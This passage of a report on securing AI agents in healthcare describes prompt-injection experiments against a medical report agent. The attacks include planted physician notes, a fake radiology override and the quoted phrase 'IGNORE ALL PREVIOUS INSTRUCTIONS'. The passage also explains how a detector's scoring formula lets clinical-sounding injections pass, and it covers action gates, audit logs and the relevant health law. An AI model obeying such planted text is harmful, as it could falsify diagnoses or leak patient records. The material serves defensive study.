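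In the clinic, this check would look for symptoms, examination results or tests that support heart failure. If it found none, it would mark the diagnosis as unsupported. The clinic should then add that warning to the held claim rather than delete the diagnosis, which could be true. In the hardest set of exam questions, adding a true expert note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%. With the defence on, accuracy reached only 52%, because the checking model couldn't confirm many of the true notes. A specialist's referral letter likewise often contains information that the clinic's own chart can't yet confirm.

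The defence also treats every finding in the record as true. If the letter in version B includes an invented heart scan result, the false diagnosis has support and passes. A treatment the patient never received could also pass, because the software may label it as patient history. To catch either one, someone has to check with the laboratory or practice that supposedly produced the record.

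## What happened when the controls were combined in healthcare systems?

Most researchers have tested one control at a time, usually outside medicine. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Liam Kearns combined several in a working medical application. He tested the old and new versions in May and June 2026.

The application uses a language model to turn a doctor's notes on a visit and the patient's details into a hospital report in PDF form. For a Covid-19 visit, it also uses the patient's chest X-ray. An image classifier called Covid-Net estimates the probability of Covid-19, and a search finds similar X-rays with known diagnoses. Kearns invented the patients and took the X-rays from a public collection.

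### The old design and the new one

In the original design, a single agent had access to every tool and all the data. The software built the agent's prompt from client-side copies of the records. A logged-in user could edit those copies with a common security-testing tool, adding text to the prompt without touching the database. All users also shared one running conversation with the agent, so an injection in one user's request could reveal another patient's report.

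The new design builds each prompt on the server from the stored records and divides the work among four agents. A router, which sees no patient data, decides which agents and tools a report needs. A search agent fetches the patient's record, and an X-ray agent runs Covid-Net and the similarity search without seeing the patient's personal details. A writing agent then produces the report. Each agent handles one request and keeps no conversation afterward.

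A policy file lists the tools each agent may call. The software blocks and logs every other call, so the file acts as a simple action gate. Another check looks for unauthorized tool calls before an agent's output moves on.

The last addition is a detector, which scores the report request and the visit's text fields before any model reads them:

> risk = 0.65 × similarity + 0.35 × anomaly + keywords

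Similarity measures how close the text is in meaning to the nearest of 55 known injection phrases. Anomaly measures how far the text lies from the average of a set of harmless examples, and a text three times as far away as usual scores 1. The keyword term adds a fixed amount for each of five categories of suspicious words, up to 0.6. The software caps the total at 1. It rejects requests that score 0.70 or more. It logs requests that score between 0.40 and 0.70 as suspicious but lets them through.

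The formula gives high scores to crude attacks and low scores to text that sounds like a doctor wrote it. Suppose a planted note has an anomaly score of 0.4 and contains no suspicious words. The anomaly term contributes 0.14, so the detector rejects the note only if its similarity reaches about 0.86, which would require a near match to a known injection phrase. The detector rejected no legitimate requests in the accuracy tests.

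### What the redesign stopped

Kearns tested both designs with five small, cheap models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and three from OpenAI (GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano). He wrote 20 attacks for each of three routes. The attacker could alter the request on its way to the server, write in a free-text field of the chart, or add text to the reference X-ray records that the search returns. An attack succeeded if it changed the output in the direction the attacker wanted.

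Altered requests succeeded 59% of the time against the old design. Kearns didn't run them against the new design because text from the user's side no longer enters the prompt. As a result, there were 300 attack trials on the old design and 200 on the new one.

Attack success through retrieved records fell from 31% to 10%, and through chart fields from 42% to 25%. Each percentage comes from 20 attacks, each tried on five models, so the 100 trials aren't independent. Counting by attack gives a similar result. Of the 20 attacks through retrieved records, 13 worked on fewer models in the new design and one worked on more. For chart fields, ten worked on fewer models and two worked on more, which is weaker evidence of an improvement.

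The improvement depended heavily on what the attacker wanted:

| Attacker's goal | Trials per design | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis, through retrieved records | 50 | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Change the diagnosis, through chart fields | 30 | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Disclose patient data or hidden instructions | 70 | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Make the agent use a tool it shouldn't | 25 | 28.0% | 0% |
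| Replace the report with other text | 25 | 40.0% | 0% |

The last three rows of the table cover attacks outside the agent's task. Their combined success rate fell from 21.7% (26 trials) to 2.5% (three trials). Those three revealed information such as the agent's instructions or its list of tools. Patient records leaked in seven trials with the old design and in none with the new one. Of the 35 attacks in total that still worked, 32 altered diagnoses.

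Kearns sorted the attacks by goal only after he knew the results, and some had more than one goal, so the table is exploratory. He also wrote, ran and scored every attack, and he knew which design he was scoring. This matters little for flipped diagnoses, which are easy to score objectively, but scoring some of the attacks through chart fields took judgment.

It is also hard to tell which controls stopped the attacks. In 43 trials, an attack that had succeeded against the old design failed against the new one. The tool list stopped six of these attacks. In each, the model followed the planted text and tried to make the tool call, but the software blocked it.

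The detector accounts for at most another six. It rejected two of the 20 chart-field attacks, both blunt commands such as "IGNORE ALL PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS". The rest of the design might have stopped those anyway. Both of the tested attacks that split up their words got past the detector. It never examined the retrieved records, so it couldn't have caught anything planted there.

That leaves 31 trials without a clear explanation. Server-built prompts, divided data and the final check on tool calls could all have contributed. Chance could have too, because each attack ran only once per model. Five attacks succeeded only against the new design.

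The old design was easy to improve on, so a clinic that already builds its prompts on the server and limits its agent's tools should expect a smaller gain. Kearns suggests testing a well-secured single agent next, which would show whether dividing the work among four agents helps. He also didn't test attackers who adapt to the defences, and they would probably succeed more often than the 10% and 25% found here.

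### Why altered diagnoses still got through

Two of the most successful attacks looked like notes from a physician and told the model to report a particular probability of Covid-19. They passed the detector and worked on all five models in both designs. Another was a note in a retrieved record that claimed a verified override by the radiology department and cited an invented ticket number. It worked on four of the five models in the new design.

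The new design controls which records an agent can open, which tools it can call and where its output goes. This keeps an attacker from using the agent to get another patient's record, which it can no longer access. An attacker could still change a diagnosis through the agent, because that only requires altering the report the agent is supposed to write.

Suppose the clinic rebuilt its referral agent in the same way and then received version B of the letter, with its false diagnosis of heart failure. The server would build the prompt from the stored chart, which includes the letter. The agent that prepares claims would see only the letter, the diagnoses and the insurance details, but those are enough to write a false claim. Its tool list would include `file_claim`, because filing claims is its job. The detector would probably give the false diagnosis a low score, because it reads like an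 ordinary clinical sentence. Version B may even be harder to stop than the fake physician's notes, because it contains no instructions, while the notes at least told the model what to report.

Diagnoses altered through retrieved records did become less common. Kearns suggests this is because the writing agent read the chart fields directly but received the retrieved material only through the X-ray agent's structured output. He didn't log how each agent handled the text, so this is a hypothesis. If he is right, the clinic would benefit somewhat from having one agent reduce a letter to a few fixed fields before another agent acts on it, though a false diagnosis could still be passed on in the diagnosis field.

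Adding agents doesn't help if they all read the same planted text. Sakib and colleagues compared single models with MDAgents, a system that can assign a medical case to a team of agents. With a Llama model, attacks succeeded in 60.9% of cases against MDAgents and 52.2% against the single model. With Qwen, another open model, the rates were 26.8% and 28.7%.

The agents often made the same mistake, so they could not outvote it. Without an attack, most of the agents in a Llama team agreed on a wrong answer in about one in five records. With planted text, this rose to almost two thirds, and the answer was nearly always the attacker's. Kearns's agents see different data, but the one that writes the report still has to read what the doctor wrote.

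### Writing the diagnosis with ordinary code

In the new design, Covid-Net's result still reaches the report through the writing agent, so planted text can change it on the way. Kearns proposes keeping the number out of the model's hands:

1. Covid-Net estimates the probability from the X-ray.
2. The writing agent drafts the report.
3. Ordinary code writes Covid-Net's number into the report, replacing whatever the model put there.
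4. The software compares the model's sentences about the diagnosis with that number and flags any disagreement for review before releasing the report.

This applies the idea behind CaMeL, described earlier, to the content of a report instead of the agent's steps. Kearns hasn't tested it. The third step is simple, but the fourth involves checking free text, which may require another model that can also make mistakes.

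The method also protects only values that come from a source the attacker can't change. If someone alters the diagnosis label on a reference X-ray, the code will copy the wrong label. Covid-Net can also be wrong without an attack, and the report will then contain its error.

The clinic has no equivalent of Covid-Net for heart failure. Its software could copy diagnosis codes into a claim from its own doctors' entries instead of letting the model write them. In version B there would be no such entry, so the claim would go to billing staff. The clinic's gate already holds such claims, but copying would also prevent the model from garbling a correct code.

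Where no trusted tool supplies a value, the clinic could use the defence from Sakib and colleagues, which checks each clinical judgment against the patient's findings. This defence depends on keeping the planted text out of the evidence. Attacks using a fake expert note succeeded in 10% of cases when the checking model saw only the findings, but in 33% to 40% when it saw the whole record, because the note was then treated as evidence for its own claims.

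Attackers who know about the check can try to exploit it. One attack presented its recommendation as a finding so that the software would file it with the evidence. Attacks designed to beat a particular step of the defence succeeded in 3% to 14% of cases, compared with 19% to 52% with no defence.

The check costs about $2 per 1,000 records, but it calls a small model once for every sentence, so a real chart would cost more to check than the short exam cases in the test.

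### Accuracy, delay and cost

The redesign also made the reports more accurate. Across 800 reports, half from each design, the share that were accurate rose from 72.5% to 86.5%. A report counted as accurate if it came from the right tools, had every mandatory field, contained nothing invented and gave the Covid-19 results correctly. The number of runs that crashed before producing a report fell from 24 to seven. Kearns thinks that giving each agent a smaller job may have helped, but he tested all the changes together.

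The table gives the range across the five models. Tokens, times and costs are medians per report.

| Measure | Ordinary reports, old design | Ordinary reports, new design | Covid-19 reports, old design | Covid-19 reports, new design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate reports | 62.5–87.5% | 75–95% | 60–75% | 67.5–97.5% |
| Time | 40–116 seconds | 47–127 seconds | 76–170 seconds | 89–242 seconds |
| Tokens | 34,800–42,900 | 37,000–48,600 | 65,700–89,900 | 72,000–91,200 |
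| Cost | 0.9–7.8 cents | 0.9–9.0 cents | 1.1–15.2 cents | 1.7–17.3 cents |

Every model took longer with the new design because the agents run one after another. The design added 7 to 22 seconds for an ordinary report and 5 to 72 seconds for a Covid-19 report. That delay could be acceptable for a discharge report, but probably not for a caller waiting on the phone.

The extra cost was small for most models. Ordinary reports cost 5% to 20% more. The cost of Covid-19 reports changed by between -6% and +14%, except with GPT-4.1-nano, which cost 51% more and still had the lowest accuracy.

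No model resisted all three routes of attack. Each model faced only 20 attacks per route, which is too few to rank the models by security. Larger models might resist better, but Kearns tested none.

The application runs on a development platform made by Mendix, a business partner of Kearns's employer, AuraQ. Neither company funded the study. He hasn't released the attacks publicly but may share them with verified researchers.

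### Nine agents at a healthcare technology company

Kearns's controls govern tool calls and text. A healthcare technology company's account of its own agents, from March 2026, concentrates on the machines underneath. The company had nine autonomous agents in production, and the account covers 90 days of securing them. Its architecture has four layers:

- Isolation runs each agent in a sandbox that limits its contact with the operating system's kernel.
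- A credential proxy keeps passwords and keys away from the agent. The agent sends its request to a separate program, which adds the login details and forwards it.
- An outbound allowlist lets each agent connect only to approved destinations.
- Content labelling tells the model which parts of its input come from untrusted sources, and supplies the sender's identity from the software instead of from a display name.

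Much of this was still a plan. The company's own record of its progress lists the full system as the target of a migration under way:

| Layer | First machines, 3 February | Machine setup of 9 March | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | None | Multiple user accounts | A sandbox for each agent |
| Passwords and keys | In a startup file | In a file with restricted access | In a proxy outside the agent |
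| Outbound traffic | Unrestricted | Logged, with filtering of domain names | Approved destinations only |
| Untrusted text | No protection | Written rules in the agent's instructions | Full labelling by the software |

All nine agents had the written rules, which told them, among other things, to distrust tool output and to ask the user when in doubt.

An audit on 11 March found four serious problems on three of the nine machines. Two had passwords or keys in a startup file, and two had configuration files that any account on the machine could read. The company fixed all four the same day but left some medium-risk problems open. The audit came two days after the new setup was ready, so a secure template evidently doesn't guarantee that every machine follows it.

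This kind of audit looks for misconfiguration. It doesn't measure how often a planted instruction makes an agent misbehave, so its results can't be compared with Kearns's attack rates. The company also matched its defences to the eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos* and concluded that the architecture directly addressed nine. It was judging the design, including layers that weren't yet running. For example, it counted the outbound allowlist as part of the defence against the disclosure of 124 email records. The company has a commercial interest in showing that its agents are safe.

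The account describes labelling as the most brittle of the four layers. The other three work whatever the model does, but labelling works only if the model follows instructions about what to trust. According to the account, labelling made agents less likely to obey planted text in the company's testing, but it gives no rate.

An agent with access to all nine machines carried out the audit. The author acknowledges that this access makes the agent the most valuable target in the fleet. The company records the agent's actions in a log that the agent can't change, but an attacker who took it over could still reach every machine. The author suggests that an ordinary scanning program might be safer, or two systems with separate permissions, one to find problems and the other to fix them.

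In the clinic, these network and credential controls would mainly block routes around the action gate. They would do less against version A, because `send_message` is an approved tool that uses an approved messaging service. The allowlist would permit the connection and the proxy would supply a valid login, leaving the gate as the only control that checks the recipient.

### A gate tested on hospital records

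*ClinGuard*, by Wu, Nagori and colleagues at Duke University (2026), combined an action gate with narrow permissions and a log that reveals tampering. Its agent, running GPT-5.4-mini, arranges for hospital patients to move to nursing facilities. A separate set of fixed rules approves each action the agent proposes, sends it back for revision, blocks it or passes it to a person. The rules check, for instance, that every claim points to source data and that the required documents exist. The diagnosis in version B would pass the source check because it has a source in the referral letter.

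The researchers took 300 of the agent's proposals, 200 for synthetic patients and 100 based on real hospital records, and damaged each in five ways, such as removing a required document, inventing a hospital policy or reporting a half-finished job as complete. A fault counted as caught only if the right check flagged the damaged proposal but not the original. The gate caught 91.1% of the faults in the synthetic cases and 87.4% in those based on hospital records.

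The result was weakest for missing documents, at 56.5% in the synthetic cases. Every original proposal already lacked a required form, so the check often flagged both the original and the damaged version. The damage still changed the gate's decision from "revise" to a block in 95% of cases.

The researchers based the five faults on the gate's own rules, so a high catch rate mostly confirms that the rules run as written. Wu and colleagues say that faults from an independent source are still needed. A larger gap is that the gate approved no transactions, partly because the records lacked forms and insurance details, so the test can't show whether it would let valid transactions through. An overly strict gate can look very safe in such a test but leave staff doing everything by hand.

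The gate and its supporting software took about a tenth of a second per transaction, less than 1% of the total time. Running the model took nearly all the rest. The team plans a trial in Duke's hospital units, where the system will first draft actions without carrying them out. After that, a person will have to approve everything it sends outside.

### Agents in live use

Few healthcare organizations have published results from agents that act on their own, partly because few agents are allowed to do so. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), based on 20 interviews, reports that healthcare systems described as agentic are rarely allowed to act autonomously in clinical settings. Agents also face a technical barrier, according to Wu and colleagues, because EHR vendors generally let outside software read records but tightly restrict its ability to write orders or send referrals.

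Canvas Medical's Hyperscribe listens to a visit and writes structured entries to the chart, using a limited set of permitted commands. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe three months of user feedback and experiments on 823 cases in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*. The median quality score rose from 84% to about 95% over seven versions. The largest increase came when the company switched to newer models, after three versions with changes to the prompts and data formats had made little difference.

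One of the errors resembles version B without an attacker. A patient talked about her father's psychiatric problems, and Hyperscribe recorded them as hers. The limited command set couldn't prevent this because the false entry had a valid form. Eight of the 107 feedback entries involved attributing something to the wrong speaker. The team rewrote the instructions to distinguish patients, clinicians and relatives, and moved to a speech-recognition service better at telling voices apart. Such complaints then fell significantly, according to Shah and colleagues, several of whom work for Canvas.

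Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used an AI agent to process prescription renewals in a Utah pilot. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. The agent can't start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled drug.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* required a licensed clinician to authorize every request in the first phase, although the system has been described as autonomous. The early results therefore reflect clinicians' decisions on the agent's recommendations.

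In the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. They therefore disagreed with a recommended renewal in about one in 15 of all requests. Those renewals would have gone through without physician review.

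The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because physicians reviewing AI drafts can miss most of the errors, as Biro and colleagues found in a simulation. The state has begun an independent review.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. An outside team testing the system by attacking it had found potential vulnerabilities. The office considers the pilot's guardrails enough to make harm unlikely for typical users, who aren't trying to break them.

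Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and says that Intermountain and University of Utah Health have since signed on.

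## What do health law and security standards require of these controls?

Doctronic's pilot runs under a special agreement with Utah. A clinic without such an agreement has to run its agent under general laws, most of which predate AI agents. HIPAA, the False Claims Act and California's AB 3030 bind the organizations they cover. Guidance from standards bodies and security groups is voluntary unless a contract or another law requires it.

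None of the HIPAA rules discussed here mentions an action gate, a budget or tool-result screening. The table shows which controls help with each duty.

| HIPAA duty | What helps most | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Give access only to authorized people and programs, 164.312(a) | Action gate, plus narrow EHR permissions for the agent | Routes to the record that bypass the gate |
| Record and examine activity, 164.312(b) | The gate's log and the EHR's own log | Somebody has to read them |
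| Protect records from improper changes, 164.312(c) | Action gate, plus screening of outside text | False statements in a valid form |
| Use and disclose no more than necessary, 164.502(b) | Limits on what the agent retrieves and sends, plus DLP for what the model's provider receives | Deciding which parts of a chart a task needs |
| Report breaches, 164.404 to 164.408 | A cap on patients, plus a log that shows who was affected | A single wrong disclosure can still be a breach |

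### Access and audit

The first three duties come from HIPAA's Security Rule, in eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*. They apply to clinics, hospitals and insurers, and to their "business associates", the companies that handle PHI for them. A company that runs a model on unmasked charts is usually a business associate.

The access standard covers "persons or software programs", so the clinic has to decide what its agent may open, just as it does for a new employee. The rule also requires a unique name or number for tracking each user, so the agent should have its own account. If it uses a clerk's login, the EHR's log will list the agent's activity under the clerk's name, and an investigator won't be able to tell which of them opened a chart.

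The audit standard requires organizations to record and examine activity, so a clinic that logs every blocked message but never reviews the log has probably met only half of the requirement.

Organizations must also have a procedure for accessing records in an emergency. A gate that fails closed doesn't conflict with this as long as it restricts only the agent and staff can still open the records themselves.

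### How much of the chart may the agent use?

Under the minimum-necessary rule, an organization must make reasonable efforts to limit PHI to what the purpose requires. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) lists several exceptions, including disclosures to, or requests by, a healthcare provider for treatment. A practice can therefore send a patient's full history to a cardiologist who is about to treat her.

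The treatment exception doesn't cover the clinic's internal use of its own charts. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) expects organizations to give chart access only to staff who need it for their roles. A clinic could apply this principle to its agent by defining the agent's job, such as processing referrals, and the kinds of record the job requires.

The rule therefore affects the agent's three tools differently. A `read_chart` call is an internal use, so the role limit applies. A `file_claim` call is for payment, so the claim should contain only what the insurer needs. A `send_message` call is exempt if it goes to the patient, or to another provider for treatment. In version A, HIPAA doesn't permit the disclosure to a stranger, however little of the chart the agent sends.

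These exceptions may have changed. HHS expected to finalize a set of Privacy Rule changes in August 2026, according to the law firm Fenwick. The original proposal, from January 2021, would have relaxed the minimum-necessary rule for some care coordination. A clinic should check the current wording before relying on an exception.

### When a mistake becomes a reportable breach

HIPAA presumes that an impermissible use or disclosure of readable PHI is a breach unless the clinic shows a low probability that the information was compromised. The clinic has to consider what the information was, who received it, whether anyone viewed it and how far the clinic has reduced the risk. HIPAA also makes exceptions for some honest mistakes, such as a staff member opening the wrong chart in good faith. These exceptions refer to people, so it is uncertain how they would apply to an agent.

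The number of people affected determines whom the clinic must tell, and when:

| People affected | Whom the clinic must notify |
|---|---|
| Any number | Each person, without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovery |
| Fewer than 500 | Also HHS, within 60 days of the end of the calendar year |
| 500 or more | Also HHS, at the same time as the patients |
| More than 500 in one state | Also prominent media outlets in that state |

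The faulty agent from the budget example, which opened 1,200 charts in an hour, could put the clinic in the last two rows of the table. With a cap of 40 patients a day, the clinic would have to notify 40 people and could wait until the following year to report to HHS. But an attacker who opened 40 new charts every day would pass 500 patients on the thirteenth day.

In version A, the clinic would probably have to notify the one patient whose chart went to a stranger.

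The 60 days start when the clinic discovers the breach or would have discovered it with reasonable diligence. If the gate's log showed the disclosure in March but nobody read it until July, HHS could argue that the deadline had already passed.

### The stalled Security Rule update

In January 2025, HHS proposed the first changes to the HIPAA Security Rule since 2013. It was responding to a rise in breaches affecting 500 or more people, according to Bourque's *HIPAA Security Rule Amendments Now Projected for July 2027* (2026). HHS had planned to finish the changes in May 2026, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that HHS has moved them from the "final rule stage" to "long term actions". The new target is July 2027. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) explains that these dates are estimates and that the existing rule still applies.

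At present, some specifications in the rule are "required" and others "addressable". An organization can replace an addressable measure with a reasonable alternative, or in some cases omit it, if it documents why. Encryption is addressable today. The proposal would remove the distinction and make the specifications mandatory, according to Higgins and Hafkey (2026), in *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*. It would also require:

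- an inventory of technology and a map of the network, which would presumably include the agent and its connections;
- penetration tests at least once a year and vulnerability scans every six months;
- written verification each year that business associates have certain safeguards in place.

A penetration test could include planted instructions, but a conventional one might examine only the network and never send the agent a letter.

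### Claims that nobody reviewed

The False Claims Act applies to claims for federal money, including Medicare and Medicaid claims. An organization is liable if it "knowingly" submits a false claim or causes someone else to submit one. It can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim.

The Act defines "knowingly" to include actual knowledge that the information is false, deliberate ignorance of the truth, and reckless disregard of whether the information is true. The government doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to defraud it. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that the test depends on what the defendant actually thought and believed. A defendant is reckless if it is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that a claim is false and submits the claim anyway.

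If an agent files a false claim, a court would probably look at what the people running the clinic knew. Suppose version B's false diagnosis of heart failure gets through once, despite reasonable checks. The claim is false, but the clinic has a good argument that it didn't file it knowingly. That argument would be much weaker if billing staff had reported a run of unsupported diagnoses and a manager had switched off the hold to save time. A clinic that never checked its agent's claims would fall somewhere in between, and it is uncertain how courts would treat it.

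A false diagnosis can also cost the government money even when the clinic's fee doesn't change. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers more for sicker members, and a diagnosis such as heart failure can raise the payment.

The gate holds claims that rely on outside documents, which would help show that the clinic took care. Approvals logged two seconds apart would suggest that it did not. If the clinic later identifies a Medicare overpayment, it generally has 60 days from that point to return the money. Keeping the money longer can create liability under the False Claims Act, even if the original claim was an honest mistake.

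### Messages to patients in California

California's AB 3030 has applied since January 2025. If a clinic or hospital uses generative AI to generate messages to patients about their health, each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. The disclaimer goes at the beginning of a letter or email, stays visible throughout an online chat, and comes at the start and end of a phone call. Messages about scheduling, billing and other clerical matters don't need the disclaimer.

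A message is exempt from the disclaimer if a licensed or certified healthcare provider has read and reviewed it, so a billing clerk's approval wouldn't count. An action gate can enforce this by adding the disclaimer to any clinical message unless its log contains such a provider's approval of that exact version.

AB 3030 is a disclosure law, so it doesn't forbid an agent from sending medical advice that nobody has checked. Its exemption for reviewed messages applies even if the review is poor, and physicians in simulated reviews missed most of the errors in AI drafts.

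### European duties

In the European Union, the GDPR treats health data as a special category that organizations may use only on specific legal grounds. They must also protect the data and collect no more than they need. Kahani and colleagues turned four of the GDPR's principles into rules that a gate can run. An organization must report a breach to its regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and must tell the people affected when the risk to them is high. The GDPR also restricts decisions made solely by software that significantly affect a person, which could include an insurer's agent refusing to pay for treatment. The AI Act will require automatic logs, human oversight and resistance to attack for systems it classes as high-risk, such as many AI medical devices and tools for emergency triage. Those duties don't apply yet, and an agent that only handles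 referral paperwork might fall outside them.

### Advice on agent permissions and injection

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative, whose priorities include agent identity, authorization and security. *Caging the Agents* reports that the initiative had no implementation guidance for healthcare as of March, and that no regulator had published guidance on securing autonomous agents in healthcare that the paper could find. It notes that the US Food and Drug Administration's cybersecurity guidance covers medical devices but not autonomous agents. The paper instead matches agent risks to existing HIPAA rules, such as unrestricted outbound traffic to the rule on transmission security, but this is one security executive's reading and has no legal force.

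OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The first three entries are goal hijacking (which includes redirecting an agent with planted instructions), misuse of legitimate tools, and abuse of identity and privileges. Another entry covers people trusting an agent too readily. A clinic can use the list to check whether it has overlooked a type of attack, but the list has no pass mark and no rules on which patients an agent may look up.

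Goh and colleagues give the advice closest to a clinic's daily work. In their example, a discharge assistant may draft instructions and prepare medication changes, but a clinician must approve them before the assistant updates the medication list. They also recommend keeping each user's conversation separate, leaving passwords and patient data out of the model's standing instructions, and giving essential services priority when demand is high.

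Some health-sector work concerns the different threat of outsiders using AI to attack hospitals. In May 2026, Quest Diagnostics and the Health Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which health organizations exchange security warnings, published a paper on Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software flaws. The findings reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Anthropic's Mythos could amplify healthcare cyberattacks* include a warning that hospitals may have much less time to patch a flaw before somebody exploits it.

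### What the gate's log must hold

After a suspected breach or false claim, an investigator needs to reconstruct what the agent proposed and why the action ran. HIPAA doesn't specify the fields. For the held claim in version B, a useful entry might look like this:

```
ENTRY 4812
Task:       referral for patient 20417, opened by front-desk staff
Agent:      own account; model and policy versions saved
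Proposed:   file_claim, version 1; exact arguments saved
Sources:    chart as read at 14:01; referral letter R-77, from portal
Diagnosis:  found only in R-77
Rule:       diagnosis appears only in outside documents -> HOLD
Approver:   named billing clerk, approved version 1 at 15:20
Result:     sent 15:20; insurer accepted; claim number saved
Previous:   fingerprint of entry 4811
```

The log needs separate lines for the proposed call and the result because they can differ, for example when the insurer rejects the claim. It should also include blocked calls, such as the refused message in version A.

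The sources listed in the entry must be the versions that the agent read. If a doctor corrects the chart the next day, a link to the current chart won't explain the agent's claim. Even a complete list of sources can't prove which sentence influenced the model, so the entry also notes that the diagnosis appears only in the letter.

The log should also record the rule's version, because an investigator who tests the call against today's policy may get a different result from the gate's result in October. It should record the approver's role and what the screen showed, so that the clinic can tell whether a licensed provider reviewed a message and whether a clerk ever saw the letter.

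The last line makes tampering easier to detect. The software runs each entry, together with the previous entry's fingerprint, through a hash function, which produces a short code that changes if any of the text changes:

> *hₙ* = H(*hₙ₋₁*, *entryₙ*)

If someone later edits entry 4812, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 4813. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint after the edit, so the clinic should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a system that the agent and its administrators can't change.

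The log contains PHI, so it needs its own access limits. HIPAA requires organizations to keep certain security documentation for six years, but this may not cover every log entry. False Claims Act cases can sometimes begin up to ten years after the claim, which is a reason to keep claim records longer.

### A hole in the audit trail

A health record system's own log can also have gaps. Epic used Claude Mythos to test how attackers might use open-source AI agents to reach confidential records in its software. It found that some configurations of MyChart, its patient portal, could let someone view records without leaving an entry in the audit trail, according to PYMNTS's *Epic’s AI Security Test Exposes Untraceable Patient Data Access*. The finding was first reported in the *New York Times* on 30 September 2026, which attributed it to Epic's chief security officer, Stirling Martin.

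Neither Epic nor its chief executive, Judy Faulkner, said that anyone had used the flaw, according to Infobae's *Una IA de Anthropic descubre fallas en un sistema de salud* (2026). Faulkner said Epic had paused hundreds of projects to work on security. A day later, a spokeswoman said the development schedule hadn't changed since August.

Martin didn't say whether an intruder could also have changed records. Hook (2026), in *Epic Turns To AI To Patch Security Flaws In Health Records System*, quotes the *Times* reporter Christopher Rowland as saying that a hacker could erase penicillin allergies from thousands of charts without leaving a trace. An action gate that checks drug orders against the allergy list would then approve a dangerous prescription because the list would be wrong.

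A missing audit trail also makes a breach harder to assess, because the clinic can't use its log to show that nobody viewed a record if the log may have missed some access. According to Infobae, Epic says responsibility for patient data lies with the healthcare providers that use its software. A clinic therefore can't assume that buying a certified or popular EHR fulfills its own duty to record access.

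The clinic can check the EHR's log against the gate's log. Each `read_chart` call that ran should have a matching EHR entry under the agent's account. A call without an entry suggests a gap in the EHR's log, while an entry without a call suggests that something used the agent's account without going through the gate. This comparison wouldn't reveal an intruder who came in through MyChart and left no entry, because that person would never have used the agent.
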